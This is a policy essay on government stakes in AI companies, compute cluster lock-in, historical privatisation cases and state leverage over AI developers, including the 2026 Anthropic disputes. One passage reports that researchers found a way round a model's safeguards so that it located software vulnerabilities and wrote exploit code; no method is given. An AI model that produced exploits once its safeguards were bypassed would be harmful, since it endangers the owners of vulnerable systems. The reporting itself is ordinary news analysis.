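The most relevant recent deal is the US government's agreement in August 2025 to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Nearly all the money came from grants that Intel had already won but not yet received, so the government was exchanging grants for shares.

The government's stake in Intel is passive. The government got no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gave up its right, if Intel didn't meet the terms of the grant, to take back $2.2 billion it had already paid, so in terms of oversight it exchanged conditions it could enforce for a share of the profits.

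The Commerce Department, which bought the government's Intel shares, also enforces the controls on chip exports to China. Looser controls could raise Intel's sales and the value of the department's shares. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission allowed Nvidia to buy $5 billion of Intel shares, an investment that also helped the government's holding. Competition authorities often approve minority investments, so that decision isn't evidence of leniency. Detecting leniency would require comparing how the government treated Intel and similar chipmakers before and after the August 2025 purchase, over more than a few months.

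On 7 August 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over ties to Chinese companies. Tan met the president four days later, the government announced its stake in Intel on 22 August, and Tan kept his job. Another company under pressure could reasonably conclude that offering shares would help, even though Tan may simply have answered the president's concerns at their meeting.

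### Which safeguards would work

Kalash proposes a set of rules for any public stake in an AI company. The Sanders bill and the Intel deal meet different ones.

| Kalash's rule | Sanders bill | Intel deal |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or suspend the state's votes | No; the fund uses all its votes | Mostly; the government votes with Intel's board |
| Avoid board seats or give them to independent financial trustees | No; the fund seeks as many as possible and pursues public goals | Yes; no board seat |
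| Keep the shares away from departments that regulate or buy | Partly; an independent commission inside the Treasury | No; Commerce holds them |
| No exemption from liability or competition law | Mostly; companies stay liable, but directors can't be sued for pursuing the fund's goals | No exemption announced |
| No automatic rescue | Partly; the fund can't pay for one, but Congress could | No such rule announced |

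Non-voting shares would make it harder for a president to use a company for political ends, such as changing its models' answers about an election. They would do little to prevent lenient regulation, because their value would still rise and fall with the company's, and a regulator's superiors would still gain from a year without trouble for the company.

A separate fund would help if the officials who regulate AI had no say over the shares and no need for the income. But the politicians who appoint those officials would still answer to the voters who receive the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth for decades, and according to the Sanders bill, the payment fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. If an AI dividend fell by that much, Americans might well blame a safety rule.

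Norway's fund, which Sanders gives as a model, avoids most of this conflict because it invests only abroad, in thousands of companies that Norway mostly doesn't regulate. An American AI fund would own shares in a few domestic companies, all regulated by the US government. It could reduce the conflict by gradually exchanging its AI shares for shares in many industries, but it would then lose any influence over AI developers. This suits OpenAI's proposal but defeats the purpose of the Sanders bill.

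A ban on exemptions would help, but it would not prevent less visible leniency, such as an agency opening fewer cases against a part-public company or accepting smaller settlements. A better protection is to leave some enforcement to parties that own no shares in the company, such as state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and foreign regulators. Volkswagen's case shows how useful a foreign regulator can be. Agencies could also be required to explain to Congress in writing why they declined to investigate a company in which the government has a stake.

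### What a passive stake gives up

Protecting a government's stake from political abuse also makes it less useful for oversight. A government with 5% of OpenAI in non-voting shares couldn't use them to set rules, inspect a model, repeat a test or stop a release. It would have roughly the same information as any other investor. Kalash accepts this and wants safety rules to come from general laws and independent regulators, and the stake to be used only to share the gains.

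A "golden share" can give the state a veto over a few named decisions without any share of the profits. The Trump administration got one in 2025 as a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel. It covers matters such as closing plants and moving the headquarters. Within months, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected. A golden share in an AI developer could let a public body block the release of a model that had failed an official test, without losing money on its investment. The steel case also shows a risk, because the administration used its power to protect jobs in one town. A law could create the same veto for every developer, with a right of appeal, and leave less room for private bargains.

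Kalash suggests another arrangement, in which companies that benefit from public support provide research access and safety testing as well as money. They could also provide computing time. At the end of 2025, 5% of OpenAI's computing time, instead of 5% of its shares, would have given outside testers the equivalent of about 87,000 H100s. That is 16 times the size of Isambard-AI, and its value to the testers wouldn't depend on OpenAI's share price.

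## Why ownership choices are hard to reverse

A government can most easily bargain for a veto or a share of computing time before anyone builds the cluster. Once the machines are running, lock-in can keep officials in an arrangement they no longer want. Lock-in can be technical, contractual, financial or political, and each kind limits oversight differently.

### How a government gets stuck

Technical lock-in arises because chips, software and networking are made to work together. Most AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another company's chips can take months of rewriting and testing. Epoch AI notes that chips with the same rated speed differ in memory and software stability. Even upgrading within Nvidia's range is expensive for a customer with a working cluster, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026).

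A government that owns its machines still depends on their supplier. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) reports that Intel cancelled the chip line used in Aurora, a public supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, after delivering the machine. Argonne still has Aurora but can't replace its chips with a newer version of the same design. Nvidia encourages countries to build locally owned "AI factories", and its examples from France, India and Brazil all use its technology (Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*). Even when a state owns such a site and controls who may use it, Nvidia decides how long to support the chips and whether to add the secure meters that inspectors would want.

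Contracts can outlast several generations of equipment, as OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio will. They may also guarantee purchases, or promise compensation if a new rule reduces the owner's income. Investors can sometimes claim compensation even without such a promise. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany brought forward the closure of its nuclear power stations, and in 2021 it agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. A government that had guaranteed to buy a cluster's computing time might have to keep paying while a regulator kept the cluster closed.

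Financial lock-in comes from sunk costs and debt. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow or use up savings. If a suspension order stops the rent that repays a loan, the lenders have as much reason as the owner to fight the order.

Ownership becomes politically hard to change when people's jobs, tax revenue or budgets depend on a site. Congress found it so hard to close military bases one by one that in 1988 it let an independent commission draw up a list, which Congress could reject only as a whole. Data centres have few permanent staff, so their defenders are more likely to be a local council that needs the tax revenue or an agency set up to run the computers.

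### What a $3.5 billion cluster is worth later

Chips fall behind the frontier quickly. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in mid-2026, at New Carlisle in Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and had cost $35 billion. At the same cost per unit of capacity, a government that spent $3.5 billion would get about 70,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%). At that rate, performance that initially costs $3.5 billion will cost $3.5 billion / 1.49^t after t years. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Computing power sold per quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year (Epoch AI's *AI chips*), so the table uses both rates.

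| Measure | At purchase | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, H100-equivalents | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Cost of the same performance, bought new | $3.5 billion | $1.1 billion ($0.8–1.4 billion) | $0.5 billion ($0.3–0.8 billion) |
| Share of the largest site, if the record doubles every 7 months | 10% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Share of the largest site, if the record grows 2.5-fold a year | 10% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

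The faster trend would require a single site with about 266 million H100-equivalents in 2031, 13 times the total vendors had sold by the end of 2025, so the slower trend is more plausible. The replacement cost estimates are a little too low, because buildings and power connections don't get cheaper the way chips do. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost.

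In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected second-hand prices for two Nvidia chips. The A100 fell from $12,000 at its launch in 2020 to $1,900 in March 2026, and the V100 from $10,000 in 2018 to $60. The curve they fitted to these prices implies that an A100 kept 92% of its launch price after three years and 42% after five, compared with 61% and 18% for a V100. The three-year figures are very uncertain because they had no resale prices from roughly the first three years.

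Chips are useful for training frontier models for only a few years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, though that figure is based on only five recent designs. A government that ordered a chip a year after its release and took another year to install it would have about two years left.

The ageing public cluster would still be useful for other work, and could go on testing finished models for years. France's public Jean Zay supercomputer runs its chips intensively for five or six years and then moves them to lighter jobs, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Shortages can also raise the value of old chips. In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* reported that H100s rented for $2.10 an hour, barely above running costs, and predicted that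 newer chips would make them uneconomic. By September 2026 the rent had risen to $3.28 because companies couldn't get enough of the newer chips (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*).

### One purchase or a standing budget

The government could spend $700 million a year for five years instead of $3.5 billion at once. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, it would have 14,000 H100-equivalents after the first purchase, 112,000 after the fourth and about 181,000 after the fifth. The final total is 2.6 times what the single purchase would buy, although the government would have less computing power for the first three years.

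A standing budget also lets the government choose a different supplier each year. But the legislature has to keep renewing it, and a new government can cut it, as Britain's did in 2024. Even a steady $700 million wouldn't keep pace with the frontier. To hold a constant share of a total that grows 2.5-fold a year, the budget would have to rise by about two-thirds every year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) says more generally that a lasting increase in demand for computing requires rapid and continuing replacement. A government that announces a cluster without budgeting for its replacement gets only a few years of capacity.

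### What renting costs

Renting leaves the risk of obsolescence with the chips' owner. In October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour and were advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting 70,000 of them at the lower price would cost $1.7 billion a year and become more expensive than buying after a little over two years. Electricity hardly changes the comparison, since 110 megawatts, a tenth of New Carlisle's power capacity, would cost about $67 million a year at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour.

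Renting makes more sense for occasional use. A government that needed the chips only half the time would take more than four years to spend $3.5 billion on rent, and by then purchased chips would probably be too old for frontier training. But rents are unpredictable. The rent for an H100 rose 22% in the month before 정's article appeared. A provider would also probably want a commitment of several years before reserving 70,000 chips, which brings back contractual lock-in. The owner of the chips keeps the residual control rights throughout the rental.

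### Water in England and Wales

Pipes and reservoirs last for decades, so the water industry shows what happens when the original terms stay in force that long. In 1989 the British government sold ten regional water authorities in England and Wales. It wrote off about £5 billion of their debt and gave each new company a licence as its region's monopoly supplier, with a regulator, Ofwat, to control prices.

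The licences ran for at least 25 years, after which ministers could end one on ten years' notice. The government later lengthened the notice to 25 years. Long notice helps companies borrow cheaply for equipment that lasts for generations. A 25-year notice period for a compute cluster would protect its owner through at least four sets of chips.

The law has a faster procedure, called special administration, for a water company that fails. A court appoints an administrator, who keeps the service running for customers (PwC's *Water Industry Special Administration Process*) while looking for a rescue or a new owner. Ministers or Ofwat can ask the court to start it on the grounds of either insolvency or a serious breach of duty.

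Thames Water, the largest company, has never entered this procedure despite its financial trouble. Its debt had reached almost £20 billion by the time the investment firm KKR pulled out of a rescue in 2025, according to City AM's *Labour lines up advisers for Thames Water administration*. Thames had already breached its licence in 2024 by losing its investment-grade credit ratings. Ofwat chose not to issue an enforcement notice and then go to court, although Douglas (2026) argues in *Thames Water*, published by the campaign group Good Law Project, that it could have done so and that Thames would inevitably have failed to meet the notice.

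The debt also weakened ordinary enforcement. In May 2025 Ofwat fined Thames £123 million, then let it postpone most of the payment. By August the creditors were negotiating with Ofwat over concessions while the government took advice on special administration in case the talks failed (Bloomberg's *UK Lines Up Thames Water Administrator in Case of Collapse*, 2025). Lenders had gained a say in how strictly the regulator applied its rules, which the 1989 privatisation had not given them.

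Each emergency loan has added to the problem. BSIC, a student finance society, reports that a £3 billion loan carries 9.75% interest and ranks ahead of the existing debt. In October 2026 creditors voted on a sixteenth set of consent requests, including changes to allow £2.4 billion more borrowing (EconoTimes, *Thames Water Creditors Face Vote on Requests Linked to Rescue Facility*, 2026). On 1 December Thames recommended a rescue in which senior creditors would put in £3.5 billion and write off £6.4 billion. The creditors also offered the government a golden share, the first in the water industry, which would let ministers enforce the new owners' promises (Reuters, *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid*, 2026). A separate deal would postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028, if a court approves it after a hearing in January (Wraight, *Thames Water signs support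 deal with creditors holding over £12bn of secured debt*, 2026).

Ministers and Ofwat could legally have sought special administration despite the 25-year notice period. They held back, probably because the government would have had to lend Thames money and feared that other water companies' borrowing costs would rise. Supporters of public ownership think the cost is exaggerated. We Own It's *What next for Thames Water?* argues that fair compensation for the owners and banks of a failed company would be zero. That may be right about the shares, which the largest shareholders have written down to nothing, but the secured lenders would have a stronger claim.

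Parliament responded with the Water (Special Measures) Act 2025, under which executives can be banned from receiving bonuses and imprisoned for obstructing investigations. The Act also lets the government recover any shortfall from a special administration through other water companies, which reduces the risk to taxpayers but could raise bills for those companies' customers. A white paper in January 2026 proposed replacing Ofwat with a single, stronger regulator, but Ofwat was still handling the Thames rescue in December. The government had told the commission behind these proposals not to consider nationalisation.

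Ownership can change quickly when the owner wants to sell, as it did at Welsh Water. Its parent company, Hyder, ran into financial trouble, and in 2001 Glas Cymru, a company with no shareholders, bought Welsh Water for £1 and took on about £1.8 billion of debt.

### Scottish Water as a comparison

Scotland kept its water public. In 1994 Strathclyde's regional council held a postal vote on the government's plans, and 97% of those who voted opposed privatisation. Scottish Water, formed in 2002, belongs to the Scottish government and borrows mainly from it. Separate bodies regulate its prices, drinking water and pollution. No private creditor can demand lighter enforcement as a condition of a rescue, but the government, as both owner and lender, has its own reasons to avoid expensive rules.

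The comparison can't show which kind of ownership gives cleaner rivers, because Scotland has more rain and fewer people per square kilometre than England. Monitoring also differed. For years Scottish Water monitored only a small fraction of its sewer overflows, while English companies had monitors on practically all of theirs by the end of 2023, so a poor record in England partly reflects better measurement.

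### The handover of NSFNET

The American government privatised NSFNET, a computing network, in 1995 with far fewer conditions than Britain attached to privatising water. The National Science Foundation had set up the network in 1985 to connect researchers to five supercomputer sites (Kende, 2015, *Happy Birthday, Backbone*). *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, by Kesan and Shah, is the most detailed account of the privatisation.

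In 1990 IBM, the telephone company MCI and the university consortium Merit, which operated the network, created a nonprofit called ANS to run it. NSF let ANS sell commercial access over the same lines but did not announce the decision. Rivals complained, and NSF recognised that ANS had a large advantage because so many people were already connected to its network. NSF therefore replaced the single network with several competing ones, joined at public exchange points.

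| Public condition | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Use only for research and education | NSF relaxed it in 1992; it ended with the network |
| Public exchange points for all carriers | NSF paid for four, then announced in August 1996 that it would stop |
| Minimum performance at the exchange points | A NASA official asked for it; NSF set none |
| A duty to connect with rivals on fair terms | The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for it; NSF imposed none |
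| Capacity reserved for noncommercial use | A senator proposed it; Congress didn't adopt it |
| A fast network for selected researchers | NSF kept it, under a contract with MCI |

The exchange points soon became congested. The fastest connection available at one of them, which Sprint managed, had less than a fiftieth of the capacity of Sprint's own network. Large carriers exchanged traffic privately instead, and in 1997 UUNET, one of the biggest, stopped exchanging traffic with smaller networks for free. By 2000 five companies controlled 80% of the backbone, the long-distance lines that carry most traffic. Kesan and Shah blame this concentration on the missing rules.

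Others regard the handover as a success. The internet grew from 16 million users in 1995 to more than three billion in 2015, as Kende points out, and the price of carrying traffic fell steeply. Competition law also partly made up for the missing conditions. In 1998 the authorities made MCI sell its internet business before it merged with WorldCom, and in 2000 they sued to stop WorldCom from buying Sprint.

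However, a network can grow under weak oversight. While NSF was paying for the network, it could have required fair connection as a condition of funding. Once the carriers no longer needed that money, imposing the same requirement would have taken a regulator or a new law. A government that handed its cluster to a company without first securing access for official testers would face the same problem.

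### Does public ownership lock in just as firmly?

There is a good case that public ownership is hard to reverse. Investors can't take over a public body, and it rarely goes bankrupt, so two common ways of replacing bad managers are mostly unavailable. Public bodies also acquire political defenders. President Obama's administration suggested in 2013 that the government might sell the Tennessee Valley Authority, and President Trump's proposed in 2018 to sell its power lines. Politicians from the region, including Republicans who usually favour private enterprise, objected both times, and the federal government still owns the authority. A public AI cluster could become as hard to close if a laboratory's budget or a ministry's services depended on it.

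Public ownership is legally easier to reverse than private ownership. A legislature can reorganise or sell a public body without compensating shareholders, as Parliament did with the water authorities in 1989, whereas taking a company into public ownership usually means paying for it and perhaps defending the price in court. The political difficulty of reversal is about the same in both cases, and so is the technical lock-in.

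Unlike pipes, chips must be replaced every few years, which gives the government a regular chance to reconsider who should own them. It loses that chance if one company holds the site, the power connection and a 20-year contract. A government that wants to keep its options open should therefore try hardest to keep the longer-lasting assets, such as the site and the power connection.

### Clauses that keep a choice open

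The simplest protection is a contract that expires when the chips are due for replacement, after four or five years, with no automatic renewal. The provider will charge more for a short term because it has less time to recover its costs. A very short notice period would also be risky, because the provider could use it to remove a public tester whose findings it disliked. The contract could deal with this by requiring longer notice from the provider than from the government.

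Portable software gives little protection unless someone tests it on other hardware. A contract could require the operator to run the government's main jobs on another supplier's chips once a year and report the cost and the loss of speed. Buying from several suppliers gives similar protection. When Intel dropped the chip line used in Aurora, the Energy Department had AMD chips in two of its other leading supercomputers, so it wasn't dependent on a single discontinued product. Mixed systems need more staff and usually run less efficiently, which is a reason to keep the second supplier's share small.

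The value of a buy-back right depends on its price formula. Hyperscalers write off their chips over five or six years, which critics consider much too long (Fortune, 2026), and Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment from six years to five (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). If a contract based the price on writing off the $3.5 billion cluster in equal amounts over six years, the government would pay $1.75 billion after three years, about $700 million more than the same performance would cost new. A fairer clause would use an independent valuation and cap the price at replacement cost.

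The state's step-in rights need to rank ahead of the lenders' rights, because lenders to large projects often have step-in rights of their own and would use them to protect the loan. The contract should limit how much the operator can borrow against the site, since debt can make a regulator reluctant to act, as Thames Water shows. It should also state that the owner cannot claim compensation for a new safety rule or suspension order that applies to every developer.

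## When a government can credibly threaten a developer

A clause that lets a government suspend a cluster or end a contract is useful only if the developer believes the government would use it. That depends largely on what the government would lose by doing so. A defence ministry that relies on one company's model can't easily threaten to stop buying it. A public cluster might make the threat more believable, but so might a second supplier or a new law.

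### What it costs to cut a supplier off

Suppose a developer's service is worth V a year to the government, and the government's fallback is worth f. If officials cut the developer off, the government loses V − f a year. Suppose the developer is also doing something officials want to stop, such as skipping safety tests, which does harm worth H a year. Officials gain from cutting the developer off only if H is larger than V − f, so the developer will believe the threat only if that is true. If V is 100 and H is 30, the threat is credible only when f exceeds 70.

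| Fallback | f | Cost of cutting the developer off | Believable if H = 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | No |
| Small research cluster | 2 | 98 | No |
| Cluster ten times larger | 20 | 80 | No |
| Reserve for critical functions only | 75 | 25 | Yes |
| A rival developer's model | 90 | 10 | Yes |

The values of f are invented, but 2 does not underrate a small cluster. Five thousand chips are about 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and most research clusters have no leading model to run. Even a cluster ten times larger would not make the threat credible.

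In practice a developer can't know exactly how much officials mind its conduct (H). If it thinks H is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the chance that the government would carry out its threat is f%. A small cluster raises that chance from zero to 2%.

A reserve for critical functions does much better because some uses matter far more than others. If defending networks and analysing intelligence make up a tenth of the government's use but three-quarters of the value, a reserve that handles only those jobs gives f = 75 with a tenth of the computing power. The reserve still needs a good enough model and staff who have practised switching to it.

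Switching also takes time. Suppose the rival's model in the table takes six months to install. If the old supplier stops work immediately, the government loses 55 in the first year and avoids only 30 in harm. If the old supplier keeps working until the replacement is ready, the government loses 5 and avoids 15 in harm. A government may therefore be willing to switch only if the handover is orderly.

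The government also loses V − f if the supplier walks away, so a fallback both strengthens the government's threats and protects it from the supplier's.

### What the developer stands to lose

A developer may believe a threat and still refuse to change its conduct. It has a financial reason to give in only when p × L exceeds K, where p is the probability it assigns to the government acting, L is what it would lose if the government acted, and K is the cost of changing.

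Losing a government contract often costs a frontier developer little. Anthropic's main agreement with the American military was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small fraction of what the company spends on computing. If changing its conduct would cost a developer $1 billion, it wouldn't do so to avoid the certain loss of a $200 million contract, but it would to protect $3 billion of other sales if it thought the chance of losing them was above one third.

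Governments can make threats of that size through the law. A government also does not necessarily lose V − f by issuing a legal order, because officials may be able to stop a developer's sales to others while still using its models themselves.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

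On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

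Hegseth threatened both to cut Anthropic off and to compel it to supply Claude. The first threat made sense if the department could easily replace Claude, and the second if it couldn't. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors. Keeping both options ready was reasonable, but mentioning both gave Anthropic a reason to think that officials weren't sure they could do without Claude.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the military and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with criminal consequences if it didn't help with the phase-out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The government's fallback was therefore another private developer, and public compute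 played no visible part.

Anthropic had little to threaten the department with in return. The court found that Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and couldn't alter or shut down a model it had delivered. Having a working copy protected the department from a sudden withdrawal. That copy would become outdated, though, because Anthropic improves Claude by supplying a new model rather than updating the old one.

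The company kept its two restrictions even though it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts. Either it valued the restrictions more than the revenue it expected to lose, or it expected the courts to limit the damage.

The courts have partly sided with Anthropic, which brought two cases because Hegseth had made two designations under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation, along with the ban across government and the order to contractors. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model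 with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic from military contracts, but it can't order contractors to stop dealing with the company entirely. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

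The government also found new uses for Anthropic while the dispute continued. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency and NASA soon began deploying it. Judge Lin had suspended the ban by then, but her order didn't require anyone to adopt a new Anthropic product. The better model had raised V, so the government would lose more from a complete break.

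### The export controls of June 2026

The Commerce Department got much faster results. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations, while Fable 5 was a public version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

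The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the method allowed Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon owns many of the chips Anthropic uses, but the researchers needed only access to the model to find the flaw. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* nevertheless suggests that cloud companies could become something close to regulators, because frontier AI may depend on a handful of them for training, deployment and security monitoring.

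On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organisations, including some that run and defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the reported method. It also promised to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, to report malicious activity, and to give officials more early access. GovConWire lists access and evaluation before release as the first of four commitments. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises.

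The contrast with the earlier dispute fits the calculation. Anthropic had already lost its two best products, so it knew the government was serious. Changing its conduct was also fairly easy, since the new safeguard inconvenienced some users but didn't compromise a founding principle. Within 18 days, the government had changed a frontier model and gained access to later ones without owning any of the chips.

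The government's own losses still influenced the result. American organisations had lost a tool for defending their networks, and the department first restored access for the users most endangered by losing it. A government with an equally good model of its own could have waited longer.

On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. An executive order earlier that month had made early government access voluntary. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but a request is harder to refuse when a competitor has just had to withdraw two models.

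The legal basis for the June order is weak, which could make the next threat less believable. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies it may not have had that power. In June, one of Anthropic's customers sued over the order. But even an unlawful order can work if a developer can't afford to keep its best model offline until a court decides.

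### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

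Outside auditors could help see and check what developers do. But the commitments are voluntary, so their force depends on what each company thinks would happen if it broke them, and Anthropic has good reason to expect trouble. A threat to take back rented chips wouldn't affect Google or Meta much, though a ban on releasing a model would. SpaceX may have the least to fear from a threat to end its government contracts.

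### Two cases of dependence

In June 2025, after a public quarrel with Elon Musk, President Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the spacecraft NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that they couldn't end most of them, because the Defense Department and NASA needed the services.

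NASA had tried to avoid relying on one company. In 2014 it hired Boeing as well as SpaceX to build spacecraft for astronauts, with Boeing's contract worth up to $4.2 billion. Boeing's craft carried its first crew in 2024, but it developed faults and returned to Earth without them. A government may therefore lack a working alternative even after paying for one for ten years.

The case now matters directly for AI because SpaceX has also become a frontier developer, and a company that the state needs in one business can gain some protection in another. If SpaceX's AI division broke a safety rule, the government could hardly threaten to stop buying the company's rockets. It could issue an order that affected only the AI models, but officials would have to consider whether SpaceX might respond by withholding launches.

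In 1998, the United States government sold its own capacity to enrich uranium, the United States Enrichment Corporation, to private investors for about $1.9 billion. The corporation enriched uranium for nuclear reactors in plants that the government had built. It was also the American agent for a 1993 agreement under which Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for thousands of warheads, and sold it as reactor fuel.

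The agreement conflicted with the new owners' interests because every shipment of Russian fuel competed with the output of the company's own plants. By 1999 the company was losing money on the purchases, and it threatened to resign as agent unless it got federal help. The government could have appointed another agent, but the company was the only American uranium enricher, so replacing it would have been difficult.

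The company stayed, and Russia delivered the last of the fuel in 2013, so the sale didn't wreck the agreement. But the company closed its last large enrichment plant the same year and went bankrupt in 2014. The United States then had no enrichment plant of its own that could supply its military needs. A government that sold a public AI cluster on the condition that the buyer kept running safety tests could face the same conflict whenever testing cost the buyer money.

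### Public AI as protection against dependence

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the American government build its own data centres, cloud services and models, and hire the people to run them. They would also regulate private AI companies much like utilities. They argue that relying on a few suppliers gives those companies, and even individuals, too much power over national policy. Their main example is Musk's control of Starlink, the SpaceX satellite network, which he declined to make available for a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces.

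They argue that public capacity would help even if the government rarely used it. A supplier that knows the government could do the work itself has a reason to charge less and deliver on time. Officials who build models are also better at judging what companies offer them. In the calculation, a public model raises f, and expertise makes the estimate of f more accurate. Improving the estimate could cost less than raising f, because a government may already have a good enough alternative without knowing it.

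They also want public employees to handle the most dangerous models first, in secure facilities and without commercial pressure to release them. The government would need frontier capacity for that, whereas a reserve for critical functions could be much smaller.

One objection to public ownership is that it would replace dependence on a developer with dependence on a chip supplier. A public cluster would buy its chips from the same companies as everyone else, in a market that Sitaraman and Pascal describe as a near-monopoly. A cutoff by a chip supplier usually takes effect more slowly, however. A developer that serves its model from its own or rented machines can cut off a customer in minutes, while chips that a government already owns keep working if their maker refuses to sell it more. The government would have a few years to find another source before its cluster fell too far behind.

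Another objection is cost. A large cluster would need billions of dollars, while the June order cost the Commerce Department almost nothing and applied to models on every company's machines. Legal powers are clearly the better value when the aim is to stop a developer from doing something dangerous.

Legal powers are less useful when the government needs a developer to keep providing a service. The Defense Production Act might help, but nobody has tested whether it can make a company remove restrictions from an AI model. An order also can't provide the service if the company fails or its best engineers leave. This suggests using legal powers to stop dangerous conduct and keeping a modest reserve, either public or from a second company, for functions the state can't do without.

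Some critics object to the expense of public AI. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that it would supplement private investment and that the government has managed large technical projects before, such as the Apollo programme. Apollo shows that a government can do such work at enormous expense, but it is weaker evidence that a government could keep a model close to the frontier year after year, as a full replacement for commercial models would require.

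### When leverage becomes arbitrary

H in the calculation is the harm as officials see it, and they may be wrong. The Department of War wanted Anthropic to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which many people would regard as safety measures. With a better fallback, the department could have ignored the company's objections more easily. State leverage strengthens oversight only when the government uses it to enforce good rules. Sitaraman and Pascal accept that public AI would need strict privacy rules and independent oversight because the American government has abused surveillance powers before.

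A government that simply stops buying from a company is using ordinary leverage. Even Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. She objected to penalties that went far beyond the contract. Both of the year's main actions against Anthropic lacked safeguards that companies can normally expect.

| Safeguard | Blacklisting, February and March | Export controls, June |
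|---|---|---|
| A rule known in advance | Doubtful; Congress wrote one of the laws to stop sabotage by adversaries | Doubtful; the department had never used export law this way |
| Reasons given at the time | Social media posts, then a four-page memo | A letter without details of the security concern |
| A chance to reply first | No, according to the district court | No; Anthropic had to comply immediately |
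| A penalty limited to the problem | No; it extended to contractors' unrelated business | Partly; it covered two models but all foreign nationals |
| The same treatment for rivals | All suppliers faced the same demand, but only Anthropic the penalty | No, though OpenAI later received a request |

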